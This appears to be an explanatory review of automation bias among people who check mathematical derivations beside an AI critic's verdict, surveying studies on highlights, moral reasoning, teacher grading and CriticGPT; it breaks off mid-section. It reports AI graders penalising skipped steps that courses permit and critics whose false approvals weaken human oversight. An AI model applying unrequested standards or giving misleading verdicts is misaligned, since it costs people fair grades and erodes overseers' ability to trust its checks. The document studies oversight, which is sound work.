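# Automation bias when people check derivations alongside an AI critic's verdict

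## What is automation bias when a person checks a derivation beside a critic's verdict?

Automation bias is people's tendency to let an automated aid's output replace their own search for evidence. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces the term to research by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues on pilots in simulated flight. The term has since spread to other fields where software advises and a person decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

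The same thing can happen in mathematics. A person has to decide whether a derivation, a chain of written steps meant to establish a mathematical result, is sound. Beside it on the screen is the verdict of an AI model that has already checked the steps, either "correct" or "incorrect". The quickest way to decide is to repeat the model's verdict, but anyone who does that lets through every error the model missed.

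### Checkers and critics

The checker is the person who decides. Some checkers are raters, whom AI developers pay to label the output of language models. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) employed raters to build *Hard2Verify*, a test set for automated checking. The raters, most of whom had an advanced graduate education in mathematics, marked 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions to olympiad problems. They had the official solutions to consult and spent more than 500 hours on the work, or about 15 minutes per step.

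Other checkers grade students or contestants. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), a model proposes scores and feedback while the instructor stays responsible for the grade. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a case closer to checking a derivation beside a critic's verdict. Human reviewers of submitted proofs get an AI-written summary of each file and an AI review that connects them, which is meant to reduce the time people spend grading.

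A critic is a language model that reports whether a derivation is correct. A step-level critic receives the problem and a solution split into numbered steps, and returns either a label for each step or just the number of the first wrong one. The prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) defines a step as correct if its content is right and it agrees with all earlier steps and with the information given in the problem. A step that builds on an earlier error counts as incorrect.

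A critic's verdict is its bare judgement of one step or of the whole derivation. Its critique is the written reasons for that judgement, which usually name a suspected step and what is wrong with it. Developers can train models to produce either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one model to output only a final yes or no, another to label every step first, and a third to write out reasons with each label. A critique gives the checker something to test. *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts a message that the final answer is wrong and the cases need another look with a message that Step 5 counts k = 0 twice. Anyone who can follow the solution can settle the second complaint quickly, but to settle the first they have to go back to the beginning.

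Developers add critics because careful human checking is slow and may be too hard for the people available. Rahman and colleagues point out that the most widely used set of human step labels needed 800,000 labels to cover 12,000 problems. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect supervision to get harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers, so they plan to use AI for part of the oversight. Comparing a final answer with a known one is easy, but a right answer can rest on a false step, a warning included in the critic prompts in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). A proof also often has no short answer to compare.

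### The four cases

A derivation is sound or flawed, and the critic approves or rejects it.

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound derivation** | The checker who follows the critic is right | False alarm: the checker who follows the critic rejects good work |
| **Flawed derivation** | False approval: the checker who follows the critic lets the error through | The checker who follows the critic is right |

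*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gives an idea of how many cases fall in the off-diagonal cells. Its automated rule passed a proof only if all three judgements were passes. The rule's result differed from the human grader's on 121 of 1,000 proofs. It passed 45 that the human failed and failed 76 that the human passed.

Not all of the 45 are clear false approvals. The human had given 32 of them a middling grade of 4 or 5, which the judges' scale did not include, so a judge had to round up or down. When a stronger model regraded 25 of the 45 blind, it agreed with the judges on 10. Human graders also differ in what they forgive. The teaching assistants in *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) often made allowances for skipped steps and tried to work out what the student had meant. A false statement or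 a missing case is clearly a flaw, but competent people disagree about some other defects.

A false approval has two opposite names in the literature. People who grade proofs call it a "false positive", because "positive" means a pass, while people who study alarms call it a "false negative", because the alarm failed to go off.

### Omission and commission

The classic experiments on automation bias used alarms. Psychologist Linda Skitka defines two kinds of error in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, and a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or even though that information contradicts it.

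In her first study, 80 students did simulated flying tasks. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but their other instruments never were. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. The tasks used gauges and a map rather than a language model and a derivation, but the definitions carry over to mathematics if a flawed step takes the place of a gauge in the red zone.

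False alarms are easy to classify. If the critic marks a sound derivation "incorrect" and the checker rejects it without testing the complaint, the checker has made a commission error.

False approvals are harder to classify because the critic did give a verdict. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which counts inappropriately following an automated "directive or announcement" as a commission error, and "correct" is surely an announcement. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, divides the aid's errors into incorrect advice and missing advice. A verdict of "correct" on a flawed derivation looks like incorrect advice.

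The case for calling it an omission is stronger. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separates compliance from reliance. As Alberdi and colleagues explain the terms, compliance means acting on a warning, and reliance means taking no action because the system indicates that things are OK. They conclude that undue reliance leads to errors of omission. A checker who accepts a derivation because the critic flagged no errors is relying in this sense, and their mistake is not looking for errors themselves.

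When a critic wrongly approves a derivation, the checker has no particular place to look for the error, whereas a false alarm gives them a claim to test and often a specific step to examine.

Which verdict the critic gives may still matter. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a medical review, reports that automation bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students wrote prescriptions in a simulated system. Incorrect decision support raised their failures to detect prescribing errors by 33.3% in the simple scenarios, compared with no support. This omission effect was measured against a proper baseline, though again in a field without derivations.

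A checker over-relies on a critic when they follow its wrong verdict although they would have decided correctly unaided. If they would have missed the flaw anyway, the critic did no harm. The opposite fault, under-reliance, is rejecting the critic when it is right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a direct way to measure the harm, which is to count the cases in which wrong system output overturned a person's accurate first judgement.

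To count the judgements that a critic's verdict changed, the checker must record a judgement before seeing anything from the critic. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), the grader marked handwritten exams blind, then compared those marks with the AI's and made 19 adjustments. The grader raised one ambiguous answer from zero to the AI's half mark. On another question, where the AI had given zero, the grader rechecked the reference image and kept full marks. Without the blind grades, nobody could tell which final marks had changed because of the AI.

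### A worked example

Take this problem: find the minimum of x + 4/x for x ≥ 3. A derivation runs as follows.

1. Both x and 4/x are positive.
2. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, x + 4/x ≥ 2√(x · 4/x) = 4.
3. Equality holds when x = 4/x, that is, at x = 2.
4. So the minimum is 4.

By the inequality in line 2, the average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are equal. Lines 1 to 3 are true. Line 4 is false because the expression equals 4 only at x = 2, and the problem requires x ≥ 3. The true minimum is 13/3, at x = 3. The expression minus 13/3 equals (x − 3)(1 − 4/(3x)), and neither factor is negative when x ≥ 3.

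Suppose a critic checks each line only against the lines before it. Line 4 infers that the minimum is 4 because line 2 gives 4 as a lower bound and line 3 gives a point where the expression equals 4. This inference is valid in form, so the critic marks all four lines correct. It misses the error because the constraint x ≥ 3, which rules out that point, is stated in the problem but not in any of the lines.

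Good prompts are written to close this gap. The prompt in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* instructs the critic to check each step against the problem as well. The critic in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) has "unmet theorem preconditions" on its list of error types. A critic with narrower instructions would have no reason to object. For example, one prompt in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) covers only whether a solution generalises from toy cases or special values, and it explicitly allows special values for testing equality, which is how line 3 uses x = 2.

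Any strong critic of 2026 would probably catch a slip this small, but the pattern persists in harder material. Pandit and colleagues found that a fairly strong open critic, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, accepted a step in a proof by cases that handled odd m but ignored a branch with even m. It also accepted a general claim that the solution had proved only at a single point. In both cases, the written work looks fine but leaves out something the proof needs. The verifier in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) accepts a proof only if every step passes, yet it still accepted flawed proofs that presented unfamiliar false facts in rigorous form.

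By contrast, some slips are contained in a single line. In *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026), a model tried 32 times to minimise x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴ given xyz = 2. It used the same inequality of means 28 times and failed every time, repeatedly replacing x⁴y²z⁴ with (xyz)⁴. A checker needs only that line to see that the exponent of y is wrong.

If the critic marks the derivation of 4 "correct", a checker who rereads the lines to confirm the verdict will accept each of them. To notice the error, they would have to go back to the problem, apply the condition x ≥ 3 to line 3, see that 2 violates it, and know that a lower bound is a minimum only if some permitted x reaches it. Trying numbers would also suggest a mistake, since x = 3 gives 13/3, x = 4 gives 5, and no permitted x gives 4. Solving the problem without looking at the derivation and then comparing answers would also reveal the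 discrepancy.

People do these things when they suspect an error, and the verdict gives them no reason to suspect one. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026) argues that telling a valid proof step from a merely plausible one takes about as much skill as writing the proof, and often more, since avoiding a plausible mistake is easier than spotting one. A checker without that skill would miss the domain slip with or without the critic, so automation bias refers to cases where the checker has the skill but doesn't use it.

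### Bias and reasonable trust

Using a critic is not a bias in itself. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it, but they did much worse on the six events the aid missed.

*A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), written for telecoms engineers, says that a rational agent verifies when the expected reduction in loss outweighs the effort of verifying, whereas a biased agent skips verification regardless. For a checker, the expected reduction in loss from reading an approved derivation is the chance that it is flawed, times the chance that reading would expose the flaw, times the harm of letting it through. If the critic is reliable and little depends on the result, that product can be too small to justify spending a quarter of an hour on each step, and accepting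 the verdict is sensible.

A checker who sensibly follows a good critic will also follow it when it is wrong, and those cases count as over-reliance. So a count of over-reliance cannot prove bias without some account of what the checker could have looked at and how much effort that would have taken. Skitka's students had little excuse, because gauges they knew to be accurate were on the same screen. They followed the aid against the gauges even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Reading a derivation takes far longer than glancing at a gauge, so the same behaviour is easier to defend in a checker.

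In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) offer a blunter test for people who evaluate AI output, which is whether they do better than they would by always deferring to the model. They also distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias, the more general habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. A checker who always follows the verdict is exactly as accurate as the critic, so the organisation that employs them gains no accuracy from the check.

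The harm from automation bias depends on the critic and on the base rate, the share of derivations under review that are flawed. Pandit and colleagues found that weaker critics mark almost every step as correct, and that only 4 of the 72 solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, were sound throughout. A checker who followed a critic that approved everything would pass 68 flawed solutions.

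## Do people who check mathematical work follow a wrong AI verdict?

A critic's false approvals do harm only if checkers accept them, and this would be easy to test directly. Checkers would review a mix of sound and flawed derivations, and half of the checkers would also see verdicts from a critic that misjudges some of each kind. If the checkers who see the verdicts accept more of the wrongly approved derivations than those who don't, the difference is over-reliance.

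As of October 2026, no preprint on AI appears to have tested whether people who check mathematical work follow a wrong AI verdict, though an education journal may have published such a study. In some of the closest studies, people judged mathematics without an AI critic. Participants in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) had three minutes for each of 16 maths questions to decide whether an AI's answer was right, sometimes with a written justification beside it. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), sixteen people used an interactive display to look for errors in long AI-written solutions, and *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compared several such displays.

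*AI Knows Best?* (2025) has the right design for this question, but it tested tutoring decisions rather than derivations. The participants were tutors and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. Some saw only the AI's label, others saw its reasoning or highlighted passages, and a control group saw nothing from the AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, the control group made significantly fewer wrong decisions than the people with AI suggestions. A label alone was enough to mislead people, and it misled crowdworkers more often than tutors.

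Researchers have also studied students who receive automated verdicts on their own proofs. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an automated grader for proofs by induction that was about as accurate as human graders. Students who used it wrote proofs that scored 11% better. The same paper mentions a study whose designers deliberately made an automated grader pass wrong work and fail right work, to see how this affected learning. This research may not apply to checkers, because the students were reading feedback on their own work.

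### Highlights that made wrong answers look right

The closest experiment on mathematical solutions changed only the colour of the text. *HoT* ("highlighted chain of thought"; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompted language models to restate a question with its key facts marked, then write a step-by-step solution that marks the same facts wherever they appear. The reader sees the marked facts in matching colours.

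The highlighting helps the models. One example asks for the maximum of ab²c³d⁴ and adds the condition that a = 10 and the other variables are zero. Without highlights, the model ignored the condition and answered 27658. With highlights, it substituted the values and correctly got 0.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how highlights affect people by asking 63 students to judge whether AI answers to school-level arithmetic problems and reading-comprehension questions were correct. The researchers chose the answers so that half were wrong. Each student judged ten answers, with at most two minutes for each. Some students saw only highlighted solutions, and the rest saw the same solutions without highlighting.

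| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Students' accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students' accuracy on wrong answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students accepted 45% of the wrong answers with highlights and 28% without. This 17-point loss in accuracy on wrong answers is three times the gain on correct ones, and the evidence for it is stronger. The standard deviations are 20 to 30 percentage points. If these describe the spread across students, and about half of the students saw each version, chance would often produce a gain as large as the one on correct answers. The loss on wrong answers is about two and a half standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

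Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy overall because models are usually right. That holds only if more than about three quarters of the answers are correct, since the highlights raised accuracy by 5.7 points on correct answers and lowered it by 17.4 on wrong ones. The models in the study met that condition on the arithmetic questions, where they got over 80% right. The same effects would lower accuracy substantially on Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions, where nearly all of one model's work was flawed. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one, which may not suit a checker whose job is to catch errors.

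Highlighting a number may make a wrong answer more convincing because it works like a citation, showing the reader that this 40 in the solution is the 40 in the question. The reader can confirm the match at a glance, and it is usually correct. Suppose, though, that a tank holds 40 litres and loses 5 litres an hour, and the solution says that after three hours it holds 40 + 5 × 3 = 55 litres. Every highlighted number comes from the question, and the mistake is the plus sign, which isn't highlighted. Having matched the numbers, the reader may be tempted to stop checking. Nguyen and colleagues also compare highlights to citations, and point to research in which people trusted answers from search engines and language models despite misleading citations. They didn't record what the students looked at, so this explanation fits the students' faster and more trusting judgements, but those judgements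 don't prove it.

Highlights could in principle expose a missing condition. In the problem of minimising x + 4/x for x ≥ 3, a model might colour "x ≥ 3" in the question and never use that colour again in the solution. A reader who noticed that the colour was missing from the solution would have found the error, but people find it hard to notice when something is absent.

A verdict of "correct" states openly what the highlights only implied, so it might be at least as persuasive. It might also be less persuasive, because a verdict is plainly a judgement that could be wrong, while a highlight looks like a neutral aid. The students saw no verdict, so their results can't show which is true.

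### Agreeing with the answer and missing the flaw

People may also overlook a bad step because they like the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with moral questions instead of mathematical ones. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning, and the AI's conclusion about whether the action was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted one flaw in some of the reasoning: an omitted step, a contradiction, or an invented detail.

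The participants answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the final judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They answered the last two on a scale from 1 to 7. They reported an error in 69% of the contradictory arguments, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with an omission and 15.5% of the clean arguments.

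People were less likely to report an error the more they agreed with the conclusion (correlation −0.29) and the higher their trust (−0.45). People who missed a planted flaw rated their agreement at 4.08 on average, close to the 4.21 for reasoning without a planted flaw, while those who caught one gave 3.30. These correlations could arise because agreement makes people careless or because spotting a flaw makes them disagree. Park and colleagues say their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention.

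A breakdown in the researchers' appendix is a little more informative because they chose the AI's conclusions. Each situation had two versions, one in which the AI's conclusion matched the label in the source dataset and one in which it was the opposite. The table gives the share of participants who reported an error in the reasoning.

| Reasoning | Conclusion matches the label | Conclusion contradicts the label |
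|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omitted step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Whether most people would accept the conclusion mostly changed how ready participants were to complain, and hardly changed how well they told flawed reasoning from clean. Participants missed 69% of the omissions with the acceptable conclusion and 52% with the opposite one, but they also complained far more about clean reasoning when they disliked its conclusion. Omissions drew 27 points more complaints than clean reasoning under the acceptable conclusion and 21 points more under the opposite one. For each of the two other flaws, the gaps under the two conclusions were also within a few points of each other. The two versions needed different reasoning to reach their conclusions, so they differed in more than the last line.

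The same model wrote both the reasoning and the conclusion in this experiment, so for a checker the conclusion is like a derivation's final answer rather than a critic's verdict. The closest mathematical case is a derivation that uses a false step to reach a number the checker already believes. A verdict of "correct" from a separate critic might make checkers just as ready to accept a derivation, but nobody in this experiment saw such a verdict.

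The researchers also varied the tone of the arguments, rewriting them with words like "might" and "perhaps", or with "definitely" and "it is evident that", or leaving them neutral. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged arguments, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, but tone barely changed how much they agreed with or trusted the arguments. The percentages are low enough that they must include arguments without errors, so part of the drop may come from fewer false reports of errors. However, Park and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for omissions. Mathematicians often write "clearly" and "it is easy to see" where a step is missing, so the experiment is worth repeating with derivations.

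The weak performance on omissions matters most for errors like the one in the x + 4/x example, where every line looks fine but the solution never checks that x = 2 is allowed. Park and colleagues asked six AI models to find the same planted flaws, and the models had the same weakness, catching 30% to 68% of omissions, depending on the model, and 70% to 94% of contradictions. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the models' own reasoning.

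An AI judge caught 31% of the omissions when asked only whether the reasoning contained an error, and 79% when given definitions of the three flaws, with no increase in false alarms. When told specifically to look for missing premises, it caught 90% but also flagged half of the clean arguments. A critic with a generic prompt is therefore likely to approve the same flaws that a person overlooks.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to mathematics. Park and colleagues picked moral questions, which they call a worst case, because the right answer is debatable and readers bring their own convictions. Someone checking a derivation can at least settle whether a step follows. But the crowdworkers needed no training to follow the moral arguments, while a derivation can easily be too hard for the person checking it.

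### Scores that were too harsh or too generous

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise from their own subject area, which was mathematics, science, Ancient Greek or Modern Greek. The exercise already had a score of 5 out of 10, and the teacher had to decide what it deserved. Half of them read that the score came from a colleague, and half that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

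The score was always 5, and it was always wrong. The exercise had five answer elements, and a list told the teacher which were correct. In the harsh version, four were correct and the fair mark was 8, while in the generous version, one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers measured how far the teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the score at 5 was 3 points off in either version.

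When the score was too harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points to the error (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error under the colleague label. When the score was too generous, the average errors were 1.9 points with the colleague label and 1.8 with the AI label, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

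A harsh score resembles a false alarm, and a generous score resembles a false approval. It would be good news if people caught an AI's false approvals, even if they deferred to its false alarms, but there are several problems with reading the results that way.

Teachers ended up further from the fair mark with generous scores than with harsh ones, whether the scores supposedly came from the AI or a colleague. The difference between the AI and the colleague disappeared for generous scores, but the estimate of that difference is imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

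The experiment also had no group of teachers who saw the exercise without a score, so we can't tell how much of the 1.9-point error came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers who dislike giving anyone a 2. The researchers have registered a newer trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, that includes such a group, along with one that sees an AI grade and another that sees the grade with a rationale. The registry lists the trial as still in development.

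The most serious problem for this question is that teachers were given a list of which elements were right. They only had to add up the correct elements and be willing to overrule the score in front of them, whereas someone checking a falsely approved derivation would have to find the error. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates measure deference to a source rather than oversight under the uncertainty of real grading.

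Mathematics teachers may not have shown the effect. Among teachers of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, the AI label's estimated effect on harsh scores was small and indistinguishable from zero. Among humanities teachers, the label added 0.53 points. The effect was also clear among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their technological literacy highly. Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap, so the groups may not differ.

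They attribute the harsh result mainly to perceived ability, estimating that about 73% of the effect runs through teachers' belief that the AI grader was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers in both versions rated the human grader as more able than the algorithm. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have rated the grader highly because they had just agreed with it.

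### Teaching assistants who never saw the AI's grade

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied people checking proofs, which none of the people discussed so far were doing. They took the hardest proof question, which had five linked parts, from one assignment in an undergraduate course on economics and computing. For each of 30 student submissions, a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and an AI pipeline chose grades independently. The pipeline used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have since surpassed. Two copies of the model each proposed a grade, and a third chose between them.

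Across all five parts, the two human graders agreed on the quality of the solution in 87% of cases. The AI agreed with the graduate assistants in 67% and with the undergraduates in 63%. On the last part, which depends on the earlier ones, the humans agreed with each other on 93% of submissions, but the AI matched either of them on only a third. Anyone who copied the AI's grade for that part would have disagreed with the graduate assistant on 20 of the 30 submissions.

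The AI often found a real mistake and marked it down more heavily than the assistants did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allows them to skip, and sometimes for solving the problem differently from the instructor. If the AI gave only a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", much of this would appear as false alarms. The harsh grades for real mistakes would not, because "incorrect" would be the right verdict.

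In a second part, 13 other assistants ranked written feedback without knowing its source. Where both human graders and the AI had written comments, the assistants ranked the AI's first in 28 of 81 rankings, the graduate assistant's in 25 and the undergraduate's in 15. In the other 13, they preferred to write their own. Where neither human had commented, they preferred to write their own in 60 of 112 rankings, mostly because the AI commented too much on work that was already fine.

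None of this measures deference, because the assistants who graded didn't see the AI's grade, and those who read its comments didn't know that an AI had written them. The study does suggest that a weak critic's advice to someone checking student proofs may often be too strict. If the Greek teachers' reluctance to overrule a harsh AI score applies to proofs, students could lose marks because of strict critics. The lack of a clear effect among science and mathematics teachers is a reason to doubt that it does.

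### Where the results agree and where they conflict

| Study | What people judged | What they saw from an AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Knows Best?* | Tutoring decisions | A label, with or without reasons | No AI output |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Short arithmetic and reading answers | Solutions with highlights | The same solutions without highlights |
| Park and colleagues | Reasoning about moral situations | Reasoning and a conclusion | Other flaws, conclusions and tones |
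| Goulas and colleagues | School exercises with the errors marked | A wrong score | The same score from a "colleague" |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | Student proofs | Nothing while grading | Independent AI grades |

Only the tutoring study compares an AI's label alone with no label, and only the teaching assistants judged full proofs. No study in the table combines a critic, a verdict and a derivation.

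Still, in the experiments with highlights and moral reasoning, something that made an answer look right, whether coloured facts or an agreeable conclusion, made people readier to accept it. These cues did not improve people's ability to tell good work from bad, and the highlights seem to have reduced it. Neither experiment used a verdict, but the best guess is that a verdict of "correct" on a derivation would also make checkers object less often, to sound and flawed work alike. They would then judge sound derivations faster and more often correctly, as the students with highlights did, but accept more flawed ones. The tutoring result makes this more plausible, because wrong labels there did lead people to wrong decisions. None of these numbers can be used to estimate how large the effect would be.

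The Greek experiment seems to conflict with this, because the AI influenced people only when it was too negative. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies tested different things. The students with highlights had to find the error, while the teachers had it pointed out. People may well overrule a generous AI score when they can see the wrong answers, yet accept a flawed derivation when nothing prompts them to look for the flaw. People may also be warier of AI praise than of AI criticism, in which case false approvals would do less damage than the highlight study suggests. An experiment with both kinds of wrong verdict on unmarked derivations could separate these two explanations.

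The evidence about expertise is also mixed. Trained tutors resisted wrong labels better than crowdworkers did, but the Greek teachers who clearly deferred to the harsh AI score were those with postgraduate degrees and confidence in technology. Knowing the subject may make people less likely to follow a wrong verdict, while being comfortable with the tool may make them more likely to. The people AI developers hire to check derivations tend to have plenty of both subject knowledge and comfort with the tools.

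## Do AI critics and assistants make human raters more accurate, and where do they make them worse?

AI developers train new models on their raters' labels, so they want to know whether AI help makes raters more accurate. They and academics have run several experiments on this, though with summaries, computer code and factual claims instead of derivations. In the experiments that separated the cases the AI got right from those it got wrong, its help usually made people more accurate when it was right and often less accurate when it was wrong.

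### Lists of possible flaws

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) asked raters to write down every fault they could find in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story. Some raters worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from a language model, each with the model's own score for how helpful it was likely to be. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

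Some summaries contained a hard-to-spot flaw that their writers had deliberately included and recorded. Raters found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them, give or take about 5 points on each figure.

A rater who clicks to adopt a critique may be accepting whatever is on the screen. To check, Saunders and colleagues had the writers of the trap summaries judge which of the raters' critiques were valid. Raters with help wrote more critiques, and a similar share were valid, 71% with help and 73% without. The number of valid critiques per summary therefore rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

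The help also made raters stricter. They found fault with 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% when they worked alone, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

This is good evidence that critiques can point people to flaws they would have missed. It provides little evidence about false approvals, because the model had to produce critiques for every summary, including any that were perfect, so raters never saw the equivalent of a "correct" verdict. The 45% also combines summaries where a critique named the planted flaw with summaries where none did, so it can't show whether raters with help tended to overlook flaws that no critique mentioned.

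### CriticGPT

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. The team trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to comment on programs that ChatGPT had written. The reviewers, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. Some started from a blank review, while others started from one that CriticGPT had filled in and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. Contractors then compared the finished reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

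Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments missed fewer serious problems than reviewers who worked alone, but no fewer than CriticGPT by itself. They did remove some of CriticGPT's invented bugs and quibbles, though their reviews still contained more of these than reviews people wrote unaided.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites McAleese and colleagues' CriticGPT study as one where the critic outperformed individual people but didn't help the human-AI team do better than the AI alone. McAleese and colleagues claim that the team did do better. Both readings are defensible because they use different measures of performance. When CriticGPT writes longer reviews, it catches more bugs but also invents more. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT and invented fewer, a combination that CriticGPT didn't reach at any review length.

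The reviewers were good at throwing out CriticGPT's false alarms. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, so a bug missing from its list was usually missing from the final review. People who check derivations this way would correct a critic that is too harsh but do little about one that approves flawed work.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. Whenever the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters working without critiques lowered the rating that much only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. The study also had no independent answer key, so some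 of the downgrades may have come from people accepting a plausible but wrong criticism.

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to checking a derivation. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition programming problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one by reading, without running any code. Giving them critiques of both solutions made no significant difference.

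McAleese and colleagues suspect that the wrong solutions were too hard for the critics. The researchers had to generate a very large number of solutions to find wrong ones that could fool an experienced programmer, but they generated each critique in a single attempt. They also used an early critic, and a stronger one might do better. Still, critiques didn't help in this experiment, where there was a definite right answer and people could find the errors only by following the logic.

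Both OpenAI teams also found that a model's verdicts can be inconsistent with its critiques. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good summaries from bad ones with how well they could explain the faults, and concluded that even large models probably have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. McAleese and colleagues found the reverse when they trained a separate model only to classify code as sound or tampered with. On the 10% of cases where this classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A bare verdict of "correct" may therefore miss a flaw that the same kind of model would have named if the prompt had required a list of problems.

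### Explanations that were wrong

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether claims such as "Neptune has more than 13 moons" were true. Half of the claims were false, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool other people. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw the claims with a short explanation by ChatGPT, based on the same passages, that included its verdict. The verdicts were right 78% of the time.

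| | Claim only | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |
| Average time per claim | not compared | 2.5 minutes | 1 minute |

Overall, people were as accurate with the explanation as with the passages, and they took less than half the time. But on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people with the explanation did worse than chance. Their accuracy on these claims was about chance without any help, and the explanation led many of them to the wrong answer. When asked how they decided, people often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted a passage, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT.

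The size of the drop is uncertain because each group had only 16 people, and each person would have seen about four wrong explanations. Si and colleagues call the drop from 49% to 35% significant, but if their standard deviations describe the spread between people, it is only about 1.7 standard errors.

Si and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the harm. One group saw two explanations, one arguing the claim was true and the other that it was false. Another group saw the explanation together with the passages. Both groups followed wrong explanations less often, but neither was more accurate overall than the people who had only read Wikipedia.

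The verdict and the reasons always came together in ChatGPT's explanation, so this experiment can't tell us which of them misled people.

### Ten versions of one assistant

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the parts of an AI's output separately. Their raters judged whether 1,918 sentences from replies by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. A majority vote of three specially trained raters determined the correct label for each sentence.

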